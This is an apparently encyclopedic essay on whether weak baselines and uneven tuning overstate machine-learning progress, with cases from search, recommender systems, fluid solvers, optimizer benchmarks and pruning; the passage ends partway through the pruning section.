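# Is progress in machine learning overstated because evaluation is weak?

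## What the claim says and where it came from

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns a task from examples instead of following a programmer's rules. Researchers judge a new method mainly by whether it scores higher than earlier methods on a shared task. Since at least 2009, some of them have argued that these comparisons overstate how much the field has improved. They say part of the improvement in published papers comes from how researchers run the comparisons, and would shrink or vanish if old and new methods competed on equal terms. A few have argued that whole subfields published gains for a decade without getting better at their task.

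### How a machine-learning result is made

Search engines are a convenient example because some of the earliest complaints came from that field. Robust04 is a collection of news articles and 249 queries from the 2004 round of the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of public search evaluations. Human assessors judged which articles were relevant to each query. A search method ranks the articles for each query, and its score is average precision, a number from 0 to 1 that rises as relevant articles move towards the top. A benchmark is a fixed combination of task, data set and scoring rule, like this one.

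Yang, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Critically Examining the “Neural Hype”*, tested several neural networks on Robust04 using a common procedure. They divided the queries into five parts and trained each network on three of them, the training set. They used a fourth part, the validation set, to choose between settings of the network, and scored the finished model on the fifth, the test set, which they had not used until then. Holding data back matters because a model can memorise its training examples, so a high score on them is weak evidence that it will do well on new queries. Choosing settings by their test scores would also make the test less reliable, though the problem would be harder to notice.

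Researchers fix some settings, called hyperparameters, before training, and searching for good values is called tuning. Older methods have hyperparameters too. BM25, a decades-old formula that ranks documents by how often they contain the query's words, has two. One limits how much a repeated word can add to a document's score, and the other sets the penalty for long documents. Jimmy Lin, a search researcher at the University of Waterloo, tried 760 combinations for *The Neural Hype and Comparisons Against Weak Baselines* (2018), pairing 40 values of the first setting with 19 of the second. Many researchers put far less work into tuning an old method that they expect to beat.

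A score means little alone, so authors compare the new method with a baseline, an older or simpler method tested on the same benchmark. The difference between the two scores is the reported gain. If the new score is also the highest published on the benchmark, the authors call their method "state of the art". Lin notes that a new paper in language research customarily copies the previous record holder's results table and adds its own row. *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, a 2025 analysis of what benchmark scores can justify, borrows the phrase "iron rule" for the practice of basing the case for a new algorithm largely on beating the best earlier score.

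### The *Science* article and its forerunners

In May 2020 the journalist Matthew Hutson brought the complaint to general readers in the magazine *Science*. *Eye-Catching Advances in Some AI Fields Are Not Real*, JPT's excerpt of his article, begins with Davis Blalock, a graduate student at MIT. Blalock and his colleagues had examined 81 algorithms for pruning (trimming unneeded connections from a neural network) and found no clear evidence of improvement over ten years. Hutson also cited studies from other subfields. One group surveyed search algorithms and concluded that the best results dated from 2009. Another reproduced seven neural recommender systems and found that six lost to older, simpler methods once those methods were properly tuned. Kevin Musgrave of Cornell compared a dozen loss functions, the formulas that define a network's error during training, and found no gain in accuracy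 since 2006 on an image-retrieval task.

Blalock's adviser, the computer scientist John Guttag, thought that the uneven comparisons might themselves explain the stagnation. "If you can't measure something, it's hard to make it better," Guttag told Hutson. If nobody can tell which of 81 pruning algorithms is best, nobody knows which one to build on, and bad measurement then slows progress as well as letting papers exaggerate it. *Towards Evaluation Engineering* (2026) observes that machine learning has advanced fastest where researchers can check answers reliably, as in competitive programming, mathematics and code generation. That fits Guttag's remark, but better measurement may not be the whole reason, because models can also be trained on the results of automatic checks.

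Hutson's material went back more than ten years. Timothy Armstrong and three colleagues at the University of Melbourne reviewed 108 search papers from two leading conferences, covering 1998 to 2008. *Improvements that don't add up* (2009) reports that dozens of these papers claimed improvements, often statistically significant, yet scores showed little sign of rising over the period. The workshop version, *Relative Significance is Insufficient* (2009), reports that on one TREC collection from the late 1990s, a search system that anyone could download scored 0.248, beating all but four of the results published since the system's release in 2005. Researchers were reporting significant gains over poor baselines. Because most of them compared results only within their own experiments, the lack of overall progress drew little comment.

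In 2018 D. Sculley and colleagues extended the worry to machine learning as a whole. In a workshop paper that Lin quotes, they described a research culture that "emphasizes wins", meaning demonstrations that a new method beats previous ones, and suspected that rigour had not kept pace with progress. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) listed several bad habits in the field, including a failure to identify where gains come from. They wrote that researchers propose several changes at once and skip the ablation study, which removes the changes one at a time to see which of them matter. Their main example was a re-test of language models in which LSTMs, a network design hardly modified since 1997, performed best once every design was tuned equally. Lipton and Steinhardt included themselves in the criticism. They also said they were not attempting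 a balanced verdict on the field, and thought its standards had risen far above those of a decade before in some areas, such as reproducibility.

Lin's 2018 opinion piece took two recent neural search papers and showed that a carefully tuned older method roughly matched the best model in one and beat every model in the other. Yang, Lin and colleagues then surveyed 109 papers that reported scores on Robust04. In a third of the papers, the baseline scored below the median entry in the original 2004 evaluation. In 60%, even the best result scored below RM3, an older method, run with its default settings. The highest score, 0.3686, came from 2009 and is the peak that Hutson's article mentions.

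But in January 2019 two researchers had applied BERT, a language model already trained on large amounts of general text, to search, and other teams confirmed the improvement within weeks. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020), a survey of the work that followed, explains why this answered Lin. Lin's doubt was about neural methods without vast amounts of training data, and models like BERT turned out not to need much search-specific data. Lin withdrew the doubt in the December 2019 issue of the same journal, under the title *The neural hype, justified!*. So by the time Hutson reported that search had peaked in 2009, Lin, a co-author of the study behind that statement, had already recanted in print. The study's figures on weak baselines still stand, but they describe research that models like BERT were then overtaking.

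The complaint is still current. In *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (2026), large language models built simple baselines for 36 prediction tasks from scientific journals. The baseline equalled or beat the published deep-learning method on 12 of the 36 tasks.

### The argument as premises and a sum

Stripped of its examples, the argument runs as follows.

1. People infer the progress of the field from the gains that papers report.
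2. A reported gain mixes the effect of the new method with the effects of other things.
3. Those other things are often large compared with the effect of the method.
4. So progress is smaller than the reported gains suggest.

The mixture can be written as a sum:

reported gain = method effect + tuning gap + other changed conditions + chance and selection + test leakage

The method effect is what the new idea adds when everything else is equal. A tuning gap arises when researchers search harder for good hyperparameters for their own method than for the baseline. Other changed conditions include a larger network, more training data, or small tricks in the code that the paper barely mentions. Chance plays a role because a model's score varies with its seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a run. Selection occurs when researchers try many variants and publish the best. Test leakage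 is any route by which information about the test set reaches the model before the test. *Rethinking Image Processing for the Age of AI* (Qiu, 2026) gives nearly the same list for image processing, where a small gain may come from parameter count, training schedule, random variation, familiarity with the test set or tuning effort.

By a rough calculation from Lin's figures, more than two fifths of the gain reported in one neural retrieval paper came from a weak baseline. The paper reported a score of 0.272 on Robust04 for its best model, against 0.238 for the plainer of its two BM25 baselines, a gain of 0.034. Lin ran BM25 on the same divisions of the data, with thorough tuning and a different implementation, and got 0.2528, which reduces the gain to about 0.019.

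Lin then tested BM25 with RM3, which adds words from the top search results to the query and searches again. This scored 0.2991, well above the neural model. The sum doesn't account for this because it compares one method with only one baseline. A gain over BM25 can be real, but the claim of "state of the art" is still false if a third method, missing from the table, beats both. Lin adds, in fairness, that the neural model was meant to improve on earlier neural models, which it did, and that Robust04 was included mostly for context.

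The extra terms in the sum can be negative. If researchers tune an old method for years and a new one for an afternoon, the comparison understates the method effect. The terms also interact, since the value of an idea depends on what is already in the system. Yang and colleagues tested this by adding each of five neural models to a well-tuned version of RM3. One raised the score significantly, from 0.3033 to 0.3152. The other four made no significant difference, perhaps because they used the same clues to relevance as the baseline.

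Another example comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial, error and reward. An algorithm named PPO scored higher than its predecessor, TRPO, but its code also contained refinements such as better initial values and rescaled rewards. *Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori and colleagues, 2021) reports a re-test in which these refinements raised the score more than the change of algorithm did. TRPO with the refinements beat PPO without them. PPO still scored higher when both algorithms had the refinements or neither did, so the new algorithm was an improvement, but a smaller one than readers of the PPO paper had reason to think.

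It is easy to argue that reported gains mix real improvement with other effects. Re-tests are needed to measure how large those effects are, and their size may differ between subfields. Researchers tend to re-test results they already suspect, so the known cases probably look worse than the average. Lin described the claim about weak baselines as "existentially (not universally) quantified", meaning that such papers exist and are easy to find, but this doesn't show how common they are.

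### Three meanings of progress

"Progress" in the conclusion can mean at least three things. Researchers may be finding better methods, benchmark scores may be rising, or systems may be able to do more of what people want from them. Qiu draws much the same distinction between method progress, benchmark progress and problem progress, and points out that benchmark scores can rise without a better method, and that a better method may not solve the real problem. How the premises bear on the conclusion depends heavily on which meaning is intended.

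The premise that reported gains are mixtures mainly affects claims about better methods. Suppose a new system scores ten points above the old one, and eight of those points come from tuning and a larger network. The new idea accounts for only two points, but the system really does score ten points higher, so someone who only wants a working system has lost nothing. Chance, selection and leakage do more damage because they inflate the score itself, and the same system would do worse on fresh questions. How much the premise about size weakens the case for progress therefore depends on which sources of the gain are large. A big tuning gap undermines only the claims about methods, while heavy leakage also undermines the scores.

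The argument refers to more capable systems only in its opening premise, that people infer progress from reported gains. Inferring capability from a score also requires assuming that the benchmark represents the work in question, and the calculation does not test that assumption. An improvement clearly caused by a new method on an artificial task may be useless elsewhere, while a gain due entirely to extra computing power may reflect a far more capable system.

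Hutson's article made two separate charges, that some improvement comes from tweaks instead of the inventors' core ideas, and that some of it may not exist. Readers soon drew a broader conclusion. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Ever Live Up to Its Hype?* cited the finding that "core progress" had stalled in some fields alongside an argument that AI would disrupt the economy less than many observers expected. The re-tests of pruning and search algorithms can't support that conclusion, because they only compared methods with one another.

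A finding of no evidence of progress can similarly turn into a claim that there was no progress. The Melbourne group worded its own finding more strongly in some places than in others. In the conference paper, it reported ["little evidence of improvement"] in the abstract and "no evidence that ad-hoc retrieval technology has improved" in the conclusion, which Lin quotes (ad hoc retrieval is ordinary search, with new queries over a fixed collection). In the workshop version, the group stated outright that there had been no overall gain.

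The data support the claim more strongly for some test collections than for others. The 108 papers used 83 different collections, many of them variants cut from a few originals, and when two papers share no test, the lack of a visible trend can't show which method is better. On some collections, however, many papers did share a test, and their scores stayed flat for ten years, which counts against real improvement in the published methods. Armstrong and colleagues also had something close to a control, because scores on a web-search task from 2003 kept rising, which showed that their survey could detect progress where it existed. Hutson's cases differ in the same way. The pruning papers had seldom compared their methods properly, which leaves open whether the methods improved, whereas Musgrave's test on equal footing gives direct evidence that accuracy had not changed.

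### Faults within a benchmark and faults beyond it

Liao and colleagues give the fullest account of what can go wrong, drawing on 107 papers that had examined evaluation in computer vision, language processing, recommender systems, reinforcement learning and other areas. They distinguish a task, such as classifying images, from a learning problem, which is one data set with one scoring rule, used as a stand-in for the task. Internal validity is how sound a comparison is within a single learning problem. External validity is how well its result carries over to other learning problems and to the task itself. All the extra terms in the sum are threats to internal validity.

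Within one benchmark they found four recurring faults: differences between implementations, errors in building the test set, overfitting from repeated use of the test set, and inadequate baselines. Differences between implementations can change results greatly. On one simulated control problem, the best of several programs for the same algorithm, TRPO, earned an average reward of nearly 2,000, while another earned 500. In machine translation, unreported choices in computing BLEU, the standard automatic score, can shift a result by as much as 1.8 points. On one leaderboard at the time, 0.14 points separated the top two systems. Errors in test sets can matter as much. About 10% of the test images in CIFAR-100, a popular collection of small pictures, had duplicates in the training set, and performance fell by up to 14% in relative terms after researchers removed the duplicates.

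Overfitting from test set reuse is the exception. Studies of popular classification benchmarks found little or no damage from it, even after a decade of reuse, despite textbook warnings against the practice. A fault that should inflate scores in theory may have little effect when measured, which is a reason not to assume that every fault in evaluation inflates scores by much.

External validity fails when the data or the scoring rule misrepresent the task. In one set of chest X-rays, most of the training images that showed a collapsed lung also showed a chest drain, the treatment for it. The models learned to detect the drain, so they scored well but were poor at finding new, untreated cases, which are the ones a doctor needs to find. Careful tuning and repeated runs on the original benchmark would not have exposed the fault, because a comparison between models can be fair even when the benchmark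 misrepresents the task.

Because the 107 papers are mostly critiques, the taxonomy shows that the same faults recur across fields, but not how common they are. Liao and colleagues also examined a sample that wasn't selected for faults, consisting of 103 benchmark papers from four major conferences between 2016 and 2021. These papers tested their methods on an average of 4.1 data sets, but more than 65% used three or fewer, so readers had little evidence for judging whether most of the methods' gains would carry over. *Position* (2026), a paper on the evidence behind "state of the art" claims, finds that researchers still often take an aggregate ranking to mean broad superiority when the underlying results are narrow or uneven.

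## Old methods that were never properly tuned

The tuning gap is probably the easiest of the extra terms in the sum to create by accident. A researcher with a new method runs it many times, changing the learning rate and other hyperparameters until it works well. For the baseline, the researcher copies settings from an old paper, which were chosen for different data or a smaller network, and runs it once. The results table then compares one method near its best with another that may be far from it. Some researchers give both methods identical settings, but this can still be unfair because settings that suit the new method may suit the old one badly.

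Take an invented case. An optimizer is the rule by which training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that the network learns. A new optimizer brings a language model down to a certain error after 10 billion words of text. The baseline optimizer, with a learning rate from an older paper, needs 20 billion, so the authors report that theirs trains twice as fast. Someone else then tries ten learning rates on the baseline and finds one with which it also needs only 10 billion words. Tuning alone has doubled the baseline's speed, and the method effect is nil. When a gain is a ratio, as a speedup is, the terms multiply instead of adding up:

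reported speedup = method effect × tuning gap

In this example, the real speedup is 1 and the tuning gap is 2, so the reported speedup is 1 × 2 = 2. If the best learning rate had brought the baseline down only to 15 billion words, the tuning gap would be 20/15, or about 1.33, and the new optimizer would have a real speedup of 15/10, or 1.5. The reported speedup is twofold in both cases, so the only way to distinguish them is to re-test the baseline at its best learning rate.

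### Neural recommenders and nearest neighbours

*A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2021) is a larger successor to the recommender-system study that Hutson described in *Science*. The group searched six conference series from 2015 to 2018 for papers that proposed neural networks for "top-n" recommendation, in which a program sees which users chose which items and ranks the items that each user has not yet seen. They found 26 papers, and for 12 of them they could get working code and at least one of the original data sets, in some cases after writing to the authors. They then ran each neural method with its original data and scoring, next to a fixed set of older methods.

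Most of the older methods are simple. An item-based nearest-neighbour recommender looks for items similar to those a user already chose, and it treats two items as similar when the same people chose both:

similarity of items i and j = (rᵢ · rⱼ) / (‖rᵢ‖ ‖rⱼ‖ + h)

Here rᵢ is the list of all users' responses to item i, and the numerator grows with the number of users who chose both items. The constant h, called the shrink term, lowers the similarity of pairs that few users have in common, where a match could be a coincidence. Tuning this method means searching for good values of h, the number of neighbours and a few other options. This takes little effort, but researchers don't always do it. The 2018 paper that introduced Collaborative Memory Networks, a neural recommender, included a nearest-neighbour baseline with no shrink term and did not explain how its baselines were tuned.

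*Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach, 2019), the shorter study that Hutson cited, re-tested that recommender on its three data sets. On a collection of scientific articles, the network placed the held-out item among its top five suggestions for 80.7% of users. A tuned nearest-neighbour method did so for 82.1%, and a simple method based on random walks between users and items for 82.3%. On a set of product reviews, the network scored 42.0%, beating the best personalised baseline at 38.2%. But recommending the most popular items to everybody scored 54.3%, a comparison the original paper had not included.

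Simple, long-known methods such as nearest neighbours outperformed the neural methods from eight of the 12 reproducible papers in the 2021 study. When the comparison also included older learned models, such as matrix factorisation, which describes each user and item by a short list of numbers, older methods outperformed 11 of the 12 neural methods. The twelfth was clearly better on only one of its data sets.

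The 2019 study found that six of seven neural methods lost to the simplest heuristics, but this result is not independent of the later study, which extended the same sample. The 2019 study covered four of the six conference series, found 18 papers and could reproduce seven. The later study added the other two series, and all five of the additional reproducible papers came from one of them, the artificial intelligence conference IJCAI. In the larger sample, the share of neural methods that lost to the simplest heuristics fell to two in three. The figure of 11 in 12 also counts losses to linear models and matrix factorisation. These are older than neural networks and need much less computation, but they are still machine learning, so losing to them is less embarrassing than losing to a list of popular items.

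The study also tuned each baseline with a fresh search of 50 trials but, with one exception, kept the published settings for the neural methods. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues argue that those settings should already be the best ones because the study used the same data and scoring as the original papers. That is reasonable if the original researchers searched well, which they had a strong motive to do, but nobody checked. The 2019 study had left that check for future work in a footnote. Comparing each neural method with up to 13 baselines also made it more likely that a baseline would come out ahead by luck. Nothing is known about the 14 papers that the group could not reproduce. There is strong evidence that these 12 papers did not establish the advantage they claimed, but weaker evidence on whether a neural recommender would have won with 50 fresh trials of its own.

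The re-tests of search methods and LSTMs in the previous section showed the same problem in other fields. In *Are GANs Created Equal?* (2018), Lucic and colleagues compared variants of generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce realistic images by training one network to fool another. With enough tuning and restarts, most variants reached similar scores, and none consistently beat a version from the original 2014 paper. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues also cite another group's work on the related task of predicting users' ratings, which found that many algorithms published between 2015 and 2019 did not outperform older ones after proper tuning.

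### Weak baselines in fluid simulation

In scientific computing, the old method is often a numerical solver for partial differential equations, which describe how quantities like pressure and velocity vary over space and time. Engineers have refined these solvers for decades. A solver typically divides space into a grid, and a finer grid gives a more accurate answer but takes longer, so someone has to choose the grid resolution, much like a hyperparameter. Neural networks trained on the output of these solvers are meant to give similar answers in less time.

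McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, collected 82 articles that compared the speed of a machine-learning solver with a standard one on problems related to fluids. Of these, 76 claimed that the machine-learning solver was faster. McGreivy and Hakim checked whether these 76 compared the methods at equal accuracy or equal running time, and whether they used an efficient standard method. They found that 60 articles, or 79%, failed at least one of these checks. When accuracy and running time both differ, a network that gives a rough answer quickly can look better than a standard solver that gives a precise answer slowly, even though the standard solver could also run orders of magnitude faster on a coarser grid.

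They also re-ran ten of the comparisons against stronger baselines, and the standard solver won seven. The most cited article in the review reported that its network was up to a thousand times faster than a solver on a 64-by-64 grid. The network was only about seven times faster than a different standard method on a 7-by-7 grid. Another network was 24 times faster than its original baseline but ten times slower than the stronger one.

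McGreivy and Hakim chose mostly highly cited articles on simple, regular problems for these re-runs, so seven in ten is not an estimate for the whole field. The count of 60 in 76 is broader, but it depends on their judgement of which standard methods are efficient. When they were unsure, they counted the article as passing, so the figure is more likely to be too low than too high. Articles with fair baselines also tended to report smaller improvements, as expected if weak baselines produced part of the larger ones.

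Their review also contains evidence on why such baselines remain in use. Three articles reported the comparison with a weaker baseline in the abstract and the comparison with a stronger one only later in the text. McGreivy and Hakim also examined 60 papers on physics-informed neural networks, which specialists know are slower than standard solvers for this kind of problem. Only 8% of those papers mentioned relative speed in the abstract, compared with 80% of the papers that claimed better performance. Someone who judges the field by its abstracts will therefore see far more of its successes than its failures.

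### Starting models with scores that were too low

Many recent papers on reasoning in language models use reinforcement learning to improve a model that someone else has trained. The baseline is the same model before the extra training. Researchers can still tune this baseline, because its score also depends on how they test it. The wording of the prompt, the number of worked examples in it, the randomness of the model's output and the program that extracts the final answer can all change the result.

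In May 2025 Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven such papers that were popular on social media. Some had reported surprising gains from random rewards, or from training on a single example. In most of the seven, the score given for the starting model was well below the one Qwen's developers had published for it. In several, the trained model scored lower than the correctly tested starting model. Their essay, *Incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent LLM-RL claims*, argues that better prompts and sampling settings could have produced the same improvement without training.

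A developer's published scores are not neutral either, since the developer also wants its model to look good, but the essay also cites standardised tests by other researchers. The extra training probably produced the apparent gains by teaching the models to answer in the format the test program expected, which a good prompt would also have done. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) raises the related objection that researchers often test the trained model and its baseline with unequal budgets. Neither work shows that reinforcement learning fails to improve reasoning in general. The seven papers drew attention because their results were strange, and strange results are more likely than ordinary ones to come from a faulty comparison.

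### Optimizers for language models

Training a large language model costs so much that an optimizer twice as fast would be worth a fortune, and researchers have announced such optimizers repeatedly. The usual baseline is AdamW. At each step, training computes a gradient, which shows for every weight which way to move it to reduce the model's error. AdamW keeps a running average m of each weight's gradient and a running average v of the gradient's square, and updates the weight w by

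new w = w − η · m / (√v + ε) − η · λ · w

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. The last term, weight decay, pulls every weight slightly towards zero, with a strength set by λ, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. AdamW treats each weight separately, while newer "matrix-based" optimizers such as Muon and SOAP make use of how the weights of a layer form a table, or matrix. Muon replaces the matrix of averaged gradients, UΣVᵀ, with approximately UVᵀ. This evens out the strength of the update across directions, so that a few of them don't dominate.

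*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2026; first posted in September 2025) lists ten proposed alternatives to AdamW with their claimed speedups over it. The claimed speedup was a factor of 2 for eight of them, 3 for one and 1.4 for SOAP. Many of these comparisons took AdamW's settings from the published recipe for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Wen and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast for a model with 100 million parameters (weights), so the invented example at the start of this section is close to a real one.

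Small tuning mistakes can have such large effects because a model's error falls very slowly as computing power grows. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that if the error L falls with computing power C as L ∝ C^(−α), a small relative change in L corresponds to a relative change in C that is 1/α times as large. Estimates of α for language models go as low as 0.05, so 1/α can be as high as 20. At that value, a learning rate that leaves the baseline's error 2% too high looks like a 40% difference in computing power.

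Wen and colleagues tested eleven optimizers, including AdamW, on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. For each optimizer, they changed one hyperparameter at a time, kept any change that reduced the error by more than a small threshold, and repeated this until no change met that threshold. They did this for six combinations of model size and amount of training text, then re-tuned the most sensitive hyperparameters for six more. Searching at the largest size would have taken too much compute, so they fitted a formula to the best settings from the smaller models and extrapolated. To measure speed, they fitted a curve to AdamW's error at different amounts of text and used it to estimate how much text AdamW would need to match the other optimizer's error. The speedup is that amount divided by the amount the other optimizer used.

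No optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as tuned AdamW. On models with up to half a billion parameters, matrix-based optimizers such as Muon and SOAP were about 1.3 times as fast, and the best of the others were less than 1.2 times as fast on average. At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon and SOAP were only about 1.1 times as fast, and the advantage no longer showed up in benchmark scores. Averaged over ten question-answering and language benchmarks, the model trained with AdamW scored 67.2 and the one trained with Muon scored 67.0.

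SOAP's inventors were among the few who had tuned their baseline separately, and their claim of 1.4 came closest to the re-test's result. This is good evidence that poorly tuned baselines, rather than some other difference between laboratories, inflated the other claims. Copying settings from one optimizer to another would not have solved the problem either. Lion, another of the eleven, works best with a weight decay of about 0.6, whereas AdamW works best with about 0.1, so a comparison that uses the same value for both must handicap at least one of them.

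Tuning the baseline isn't always enough. The paper that introduced the optimizer Sophia used a good learning rate for AdamW, but its code did not fully shuffle the training text, and AdamW works best at a much lower learning rate when the text is poorly shuffled. In the re-test, with proper shuffling, Sophia offered no significant speedup on models below half a billion parameters.

### Two benchmarks, two rankings

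In the same month, Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) published a similarly ambitious comparison, *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*. They trained about 2,900 models and also tuned carefully, but got a different ranking. On their largest ordinary model, with 720 million parameters, the best optimizers were AdEMAMix and MARS, two refinements of AdamW that treat each weight separately. In the other study, the matrix-based optimizers beat MARS.

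Wen and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to batch size, the amount of text a model processes before each update. Semenov and colleagues tuned most thoroughly with batches of roughly 16,000 to 130,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), while Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000. Small batches produce noisy gradients, which should favor methods that average out the noise. The groups chose different batch sizes partly because of their hardware. Wen and colleagues had 128 of Google's AI chips, which need large batches to run efficiently, while Semenov and colleagues seem to have worked mostly with one to eight graphics processors.

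This explanation fits only part of the evidence. Semenov and colleagues found that MARS does poorly with small batches and improves as they grow, which is the reverse of what the explanation predicts. MARS and AdEMAMix also led at 720 million parameters, where the batch was about a million tokens. Wen and colleagues attribute that result to tuning as well. Semenov and colleagues had carried over learning rates of 0.001 to 0.002 from smaller models, while searches by Wen and colleagues at a similar size favoured 0.004 to 0.008. This second explanation looks stronger for the large models, though nobody has yet confirmed it by re-running those experiments with the higher rates. Both groups were careful and set out to end unequal tuning, yet they still disagreed about which optimizer is best, so a single comparison in an ordinary paper should be given little weight.

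### Whether the speedup lasts in larger models

If Muon's advantage falls from 1.3 to 1.1 as models grow tenfold, it might vanish in the models that companies actually train. Wen and colleagues extrapolated that Muon would be slightly behind AdamW at 7 billion parameters. Later work suggests that the advantage may instead have declined because Muon, rather than AdamW, had poor settings.

Qiu and colleagues at New York University tuned each optimizer thoroughly on a model with 190 million parameters. For larger models, they changed the learning rate according to a theoretical rule and reduced the weight decay in proportion to the width of the network's layers. With both adjustments, Muon, SOAP and a related optimizer, Shampoo, stayed about 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW up to 1.4 billion parameters. To check the adjustments, they doubled and halved the learning rate and weight decay of the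 larger models, which never improved the result. When they instead kept the settings constant as the models grew, the advantage disappeared quickly. When they scaled Muon's settings by a rule that works well for AdamW, Muon was less than 1.1 times as efficient as AdamW at the largest size.

The earlier study, led by Wen, had adjusted Muon's learning rate for size but not its weight decay. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) again found that plain Muon with constant weight decay gained only about 10% over AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters. When they held the overall size of each weight matrix fixed, so that training changed only its direction, the gain rose to 20–30%. Both groups therefore attribute plain Muon's small gain to how training controls the size of the weights, though they propose different remedies.

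Some of that recovered gain comes from fixing the weight sizes rather than from Muon, because other optimizers can use the same remedy. On a public speed test for a small model, AdamW needed 5,625 steps to reach the target and Muon with fixed weight sizes needed 3,325, a ratio of 1.69. Adam with fixed weight sizes got past the target in 4,875 steps, so the ratio is at most 1.47 when both optimizers use the remedy.

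Evidence from much larger models is less controlled but favours the new optimizers. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA trained models with up to 72 billion parameters, of which about 8 billion are active for any one token. Muon reached a lower training error than AdamW and kept working at batch sizes where AdamW deteriorated. Benchmark results were mixed. On the largest model, Muon with a doubled batch averaged 63.5 on coding tests, against 59.0 for AdamW, but 80.8 in mathematics, against 84.0 for AdamW.

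The NVIDIA team did not tune each optimizer separately. They transferred learning rates with a rule that keeps the average update size equal, and Qiu and colleagues argue that this rule is wrong for Muon as networks get wider. If they are right, the rule is more likely to have hurt Muon's results than helped them. Developers have also begun to use Muon for their main models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4 among those trained with it. These companies pay for the training themselves and have little reason to choose a slower optimizer, though their choices are not controlled comparisons.

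Muon therefore still has a real advantage in the re-tests. It is much smaller than the twofold speedup first claimed, but larger than the 1.1-fold speedup that the first re-test suggested for bigger models.

### Counting the tuning and the time

Nearly all of these speedups are measured in text or arithmetic operations rather than hours. Muon does extra work at every step, and in a small model that work can take up most of the training time. Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, gave Muon and AdamW the same budget of 23 candidate settings on models of at most 34 million parameters. Given equal data, Muon had the lower test error in all 20 main comparisons. Given equal training time, AdamW was 3–7% better on language and Muon about 20% better on images. Muon's update took 56–70% of the training time, against 6–9% for AdamW's. Wen and colleagues cite earlier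 work that brought the overhead below 10% with better programming, so these timings are weak evidence about large models. They do show that a claimed speedup should specify whether it is measured in data, operations or time. Muon's results also worsened more than AdamW's when only some of the candidate settings were available, a disadvantage that comparisons of fully tuned methods don't measure.

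AlgoPerf, a public benchmark and competition for training methods, tried to account for all these factors. Dahl and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms*, arguing that progress on such methods had stalled because nobody had a convincing way to compare them. The organisers fix the network, the data and the hardware for eight tasks, including image recognition, speech recognition and translation, and measure how long each entry takes to reach a target score. Contestants can change only the training method.

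The rules treat tuning as part of the method. In one division, entrants must submit a single range of hyperparameters for all eight tasks. The organisers draw five settings from it and keep the fastest run. They repeat this procedure five times with different seeds and take the median. The other division allows no outside tuning, and any searching an entry does counts as training time. Each entry must also work on slightly altered versions of the tasks, so a method that works only on the published ones loses credit. The organisers tune the baselines separately for each division.

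*Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the first AlgoPerf competition, which had 18 entries from ten teams. In the division with outside tuning, five entries scored better than the baseline, a close relative of AdamW. The published running times show that the winner, a version of Shampoo, took about 28% less time than the baseline on average, a speedup of about 1.4 times. That is close to the best result of Wen and colleagues, although AlgoPerf used other tasks and measured training time rather than the amount of training text. In the division without outside tuning, only one entry beat the baseline, by about 8%.

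Results varied considerably between tasks. The winning Shampoo entry was the fastest on only two of the eight tasks and took more than twice as long as the fastest entry on translation. On one image-recognition task, only one entry reached the target reliably, and it was neither the winner nor the baseline. Kasimbeg and colleagues calculated the average by treating failed runs as if they had succeeded just after time ran out, so the 28% figure depends partly on that convention.

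Such comparisons also take a lot of computing time. Scoring one entry in the division with outside tuning took about 3,500 hours on average on a machine with eight graphics processors, far more than most people proposing a new optimizer could devote to a baseline they hope to beat.

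## Comparisons that were unequal or never made

A comparison can be unfair even when both methods are well tuned. Researchers often introduce a new method together with a bigger network, different image processing or a longer training run. These are among the "other changed conditions" in the sum from the first section. A paper can also leave the strongest competing method out of its results table, as the neural search paper that Lin re-tested did. Research on pruning had both problems.

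### What 81 pruning papers compared

A trained network contains millions of weights, many of which contribute little to its output. Pruning deletes some of them to make the network smaller or faster. Researchers usually train the full network, give every weight a score for importance, delete the lowest-scoring weights and then train the rest a little longer, a step called fine-tuning, to recover lost accuracy. They may repeat the cycle several times. In symbols, a model f(x; W) becomes

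f(x; M ⊙ W′)

where M is a table of zeros and ones that marks which weights survive, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and W′ holds the weights after fine-tuning. The simplest score is a weight's magnitude, so that weights near zero go first. Some methods delete individual weights. Structured methods delete whole groups, such as the filters with which an image network detects patterns, because ordinary hardware gains more speed from that.

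Heavier pruning usually lowers accuracy, so a fair comparison of methods needs the same starting network, data and degree of compression. In *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?*, Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues (2020) looked for such matches in 81 papers, all but two of them published since 2010. The papers used 49 data sets and 132 network designs, in 195 different combinations. The most common combination, a network called VGG-16 with the photo collection ImageNet, appeared in only 22 papers. Three of the six most common combinations used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that simple models classify with over 99% accuracy. More than a quarter of the papers compared their method with no earlier pruning method, and another quarter compared it with just one. Dozens of methods were never used for comparison in any later paper.

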